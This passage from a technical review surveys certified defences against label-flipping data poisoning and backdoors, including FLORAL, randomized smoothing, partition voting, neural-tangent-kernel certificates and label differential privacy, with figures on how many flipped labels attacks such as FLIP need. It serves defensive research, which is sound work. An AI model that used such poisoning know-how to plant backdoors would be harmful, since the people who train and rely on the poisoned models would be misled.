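| IMDB | 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| IMDB | 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |
| MNIST | 10% | 97.8% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| MNIST | 25% | 83.0% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Moon | 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 64.7% |

Adversarial training explains little of FLORAL's large lead over RoBERTa on IMDB. An ordinary support vector machine using the same RoBERTa features came within about half a point of FLORAL. If those features were learned from clean labels, both machines would also have an advantage unavailable to a trainer with only altered labels.

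The gains from adversarial training are clearer on MNIST, where FLORAL beat the ordinary machine by about nine points with 25% of the labels flipped. But that test used the attack that FLORAL simulates during training, and a filter based on clustering reached 82.2%. Bal and colleagues also tried an attack from the earlier work on support vector machines. With 25% of the Moon labels flipped, FLORAL reached 82.4%, against 72.2% for the ordinary machine and 79.1% for a defence that relabels examples according to their neighbours.

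Simulating more label flips in FLORAL lowers accuracy on clean data. The main experiments involved only two classes, though Bal and colleagues describe an extension that trains one support vector machine per class.

All of these tests used attacks that lower general accuracy with hard flips. A backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged, and the examples that best define the boundary between trucks and deer may not be the ones whose labels make a network respond to a trigger. To train against FLIP in the same way, the trainer would have to simulate flips chosen for their effect on triggered images without knowing the trigger.

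## Certificates against altered labels

FLORAL's results cover only the attacks that Bal and colleagues tried. A certificate proves that changing r or fewer labels cannot alter a given prediction, so it also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet.

### What a certificate promises

A prediction's radius is the largest number of label flips that can never change it. If an attack succeeds with 23 flips, the radius is at most 22. If the attack fails, the radius could still be below 23, because a better choice of flips might succeed. A certificate proves a lower bound on the radius. An exact certificate finds the radius itself, while an incomplete one may give a bound well below it.

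The trainer usually has to compute certificates from labels that the attacker may already have changed, but the certificates are still valid. If the delivered labels differ from the honest ones in at most r places, the honest labels are among the alternatives that the certificate covers, so training on them would have given the same prediction.

A certified prediction may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a truck has an unlimited radius but is correct on only a tenth of the images. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose radius is provably at least r. They normally assume that the attacker can choose a different set of label flips for each test input, which is a stronger attack than most real ones.

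A certificate can also cover an image with a trigger, but the trainer has to compute it for that image. The published figures below are for ordinary test images. The radius could be smaller for an image with a trigger, because the trigger might make the model less certain.

### Averaging over random flips

The first certificates for individual predictions came from Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Imagine that a trainer flips each label at random with probability q, trains a model, and repeats this many times. The final answer is the one that most of the models give. An attacker who changes a few labels only slightly shifts the distribution of randomly flipped labels, so a large majority can't turn into a minority. With two classes, if a share p of the models agree, the answer is safe against

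r = log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

flips, rounded down. If 99% of the models agree, this gives 19 flips when q is 0.4 and none when q is 0.1. More noise hides the attacker's changes better, but it also makes the models worse and the majorities smaller.

Certifying 100 flips with q = 0.1 would require showing that the share of dissenting models is below 10⁻¹⁵³, which no practical amount of sampling could do. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ α_i y_i, with weights α_i that depend only on the inputs. A Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random terms, then limits the share of dissenting models. The features must be obtained without using the suspect labels.

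On a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, simple attacks with at most 23 label flips could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips.

### Voting among models that share no labels

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, more than doubled the CIFAR-10 figure with a simpler argument. They divide the training set into k separate parts, train one model on the labels in each part, and let the models vote. Each label is used to train only one model, so changing it can change at most one vote.

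Suppose 50 models vote, with 32 for truck, 14 for deer and four for other classes. The attacker does best by turning truck votes into deer votes, since each one narrows the gap of 18 by two. After eight altered labels, truck still leads by at least 24 to 22. A ninth can produce a tie at 23. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so nine alterations are safe if truck comes before deer in the list of classes, and only eight are safe otherwise. In general, if the winner c has n_c votes, the guaranteed number is

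⌊(n_c − max (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

The maximum is over all other classes c′, and the bracket adds one vote to any class that would win a tie.

The division into parts must not depend on the labels. If it did, changing a label could move an image to another part and affect two models. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images by their pixel values and assign them to the parts in turn. They also fix the random seeds and the order of the training data, because the proof requires each model to be a deterministic function of its data.

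The table shows their results for attacks that alter only labels. The median radius here is the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. It can't exceed k/2.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 500 |
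| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 1,500 |

With 1,000 models, each one learns from only 50 labelled images. So few are enough because all the models share features learned from the whole training set without labels. The guarantee therefore assumes that the images are trustworthy. Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who can add or remove images. Its best median certificate on CIFAR-10 covered nine insertions or deletions, with a clean accuracy of 70%.

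The median certificate of 392 flips is above the 300 that FLIP's four-corner patch needed to work 95% of the time, but far below the 1,500 in FLIP's larger attack. Even if every model voted the same way, certifying the result against 1,500 flips would take at least 3,000 models, each with about 17 labelled images.

Voting can also protect numerical predictions if the models' outputs are combined by taking their median, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) showed in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*. Suppose 40 of 51 models put the probability of fraud below 0.3. The median stays below 0.3 as long as 26 of them do, so if each altered label affects only one model, an attacker can alter 14 labels without raising the median to 0.3.

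### Exact certificates for wide networks

The voting argument assumes that one altered label is enough to change a model's vote, which is very pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of labels. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many label flips it would take to switch each model to each class, then find the combination with the fewest flips that changes the result. Suppose three models all vote for truck, deer is the only alternative, and switching them would take 5, 20 and 40 flips. The attacker must switch two of the models, which takes at least 25 flips, so the result is guaranteed to withstand 24 flips, compared with only one under the ordinary voting argument.

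Certifying a neural network requires knowing how training responds to every possible set of label flips. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) does this with the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, the kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, averaged over random starting parameters. If the network is infinitely wide and uses the right loss, training it is equivalent to fitting a support vector machine with this kernel. That fitting problem is convex, so the paper replaces it with the equations that its solution must satisfy. This turns the attacker's nested problem into a single mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation over both continuous and yes-or-no variables.

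LabelCert is exact for infinitely wide networks, but the program it solves has three yes-or-no variables per label and quickly becomes too slow as the number of labels grows. The experiments used graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another, with only 10 or 20 labels per class. On one two-class dataset with 20 labels, flipping one label reduced certified accuracy to 79.1% for the most robust architecture and 22.7% for a network that ignored the links.

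They also computed collective certificates, which count how many test predictions stay the same when the attacker must choose one set of flips for all of them. With four of the 20 labels flipped, the method could not certify any prediction separately, yet in several of the graph networks any single set of flips was guaranteed to leave more than 40% of predictions unchanged. A backdoor attacker also has to make one set of flips work on many inputs, so certificates for separate predictions may understate a model's resistance to backdoors.

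Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the kernel method fast enough for CIFAR-10 by regularising the support vector machine strongly. Every training example then has the same weight whatever the labels are, and the score becomes a vote weighted by similarity to the test input. With two classes, the best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the score until it changes sign. If five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1, the score is 10. Flipping the first label reduces it to 2, and flipping the second as well reduces it to −4, so changing the prediction takes at least two flips.

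With ten models and a related kernel method, the median radius on CIFAR-10 was 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same kind. Both are well below Levine and Feizi's 392. The true gap is even larger, because Mohgaonkar and colleagues leave misclassified images out of their median, which can only raise it. Levine and Feizi's 2020 result is therefore still the best CIFAR-10 median among these methods. The base models seem to matter a great deal, since 1,000 of them gave 392 in one case and 173 in the other.

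The newer method is better against large attacks. A single kernel machine trained on all the labels kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's method certified nothing beyond 500. The single machine also had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of them, so dividing the data can lose robustness that the base model already has.

A network of ordinary width is only approximately equivalent to a kernel machine. The approximation improves as the network gets wider, but *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* warns that the resulting guarantees may be incomplete at finite width. A trainer who needs the guarantee to hold exactly could deploy the kernel machine itself.

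An exact certificate also doesn't show whether a different model would be more robust. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) divides the labels among models. Its method does almost as well as LabelCert when 5% of the labels are altered and better when 10% are, and it can handle far larger graphs.

### Counting flips for a linear classifier

Gupta and colleagues compute a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must change to mislead a linear classifier. They split the data into small parts, find the minimum for each part and add up the results. The sum can't exceed the true minimum for the full dataset, because a classifier that gives the attacker's answer must disagree with at least the minimum number of labels in every part.

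This lower bound is usually weak. On 11 of the 15 datasets, it averaged less than one label. On census data with 80,136 training examples, the lower bound averaged 87 labels and the upper bound 2,542. The lower bound was zero for most test inputs but exceeded 500 for 5% of them.

The count assumes a perfect fit to the altered labels, so even a large count does not certify an ordinary classifier. If every linear classifier misfits at least 500 of the honest labels, the count is at least 500 for every possible answer, including the one a model trained on the honest labels already gives. Real training algorithms produce a classifier even when it misfits some labels, so changing a few labels might be enough to alter its predictions.

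The conditions that rule out K flips against DPO protect against only one target policy at a time. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents the first certified guarantees for generated text, including text from models trained on preference labels.

### Label differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing much about any one person's data, but it also limits what an attacker can do with a few labels. A randomised training procedure has label differential privacy with parameter ε if changing one label multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε). Changing k labels one after another multiplies it by at most exp(ε) each time, so

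P(outcome with k altered labels) ≤ exp(kε) · P(outcome with honest labels)

An outcome can be a single prediction or a property of the whole model, such as having a backdoor with a success rate above 90%. The bound therefore covers properties of the whole model, which certificates for individual predictions do not.

With ε = 0.1, ten altered labels can multiply a probability by at most 2.7. If training on unaltered labels produces a certain backdoor once in 1,000 runs, the attacker can raise this to at most 2.7 in 1,000. At 70 altered labels, the bound on this probability exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the attacker. For FLIP's 1,500 flips, the factor is exp(150), or about 10⁶⁵.

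A smaller ε extends the guarantee but makes the labels less useful. The simplest way to achieve label differential privacy is to randomise every label before training. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, this keeps the true label 10.9% of the time and replaces it with each of the other nine 9.9% of the time, which leaves very little to learn from. Adding noise during training instead can preserve more accuracy, but the factor exp(kε) stays the same.

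Smoothing with random label flips is closely related to differential privacy. With two classes, flipping each label with probability q gives ε = log((1 − q)/q). If 99% of the models agree and q is 0.4, the privacy bound guarantees the prediction against nine altered labels, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula guarantees it against 19. At q = 0.1, the privacy bound covers one altered label and the formula covers none. Neither bound is exact, and Sabanayagam and colleagues describe certificates based on differential privacy as inherently incomplete. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) combines poisoning certificates and differential privacy in one framework.

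### Certificates for soft labels

The proof for partition voting applies unchanged to soft labels. It depends only on which model receives an altered label, not on how far the label moved, so even an invalid label such as (−9, 10, 0) can change only one vote. The kernel method with fixed weights also extends to a few altered soft labels, provided they are valid. The gap between two classes' scores is linear in each label, so the most damaging replacement is always a hard label, which the calculation already covers.

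Neither method helps when an attacker changes every label slightly, as in the softFLIP attack of Jha and colleagues. All 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels may then count as altered, and every model in the vote trains on poisoned data.

If several suppliers provide the labels, the trainer could train one model per supplier instead of dividing the data at random. A hostile supplier then controls only one vote, no matter how many labels it alters or how small the changes are. If ten suppliers' models vote eight to two, two hostile suppliers cannot change the result, but three could produce a tie. Each supplier has to label enough data to train a useful model, and the scheme doesn't help a trainer with a single teacher.

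A certificate in total L1 distance would need a limit on how much a prediction can change for each unit of label movement. For a linear least-squares classifier, this limit is easy to derive. Let α_i again be the weight of training label i in the score for a test input, and let D be the lead of the top class over the runner-up. Moving label i by an L1 distance of e_i changes the gap between any two classes by at most |α_i|e_i. The prediction is therefore safe if the total movement is less than

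D / max_i |α_i|

If the lead is 0.6 and the largest weight is 0.002, the labels can move by any total below 300 without changing the prediction, or an average below 0.006 across 50,000 labels. If the trainer instead caps the movement of each label at e, the prediction is safe whenever e is less than D / Σ_i |α_i|. When the absolute values of the weights sum to 5, every label can move by just under 0.12. The same reasoning works for a kernel machine with fixed weights. In both cases, the features must not depend on the supplied labels.

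A network trained in the usual way has no fixed weights α_i, so a certificate has to track the attacker's influence through every training step. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this by computing a range that contains every value each parameter could reach. The method allows bounded changes to labels, so it can in principle cover small changes to every label. But the ranges widen at every step, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that within a few iterations they become too wide to guarantee anything, especially with many classes.

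*MIBP-Cert* (2024) comes closer to a certificate in total L1 distance. It bounds the reachable parameters by solving an optimisation problem at each step, and it accepts constraints that link the changes made to different training examples, such as a limit on the total L1 movement of all the labels. But the method is best suited to tabular data, and a distillation run with 50,000 images and a deep network would be a far larger problem.
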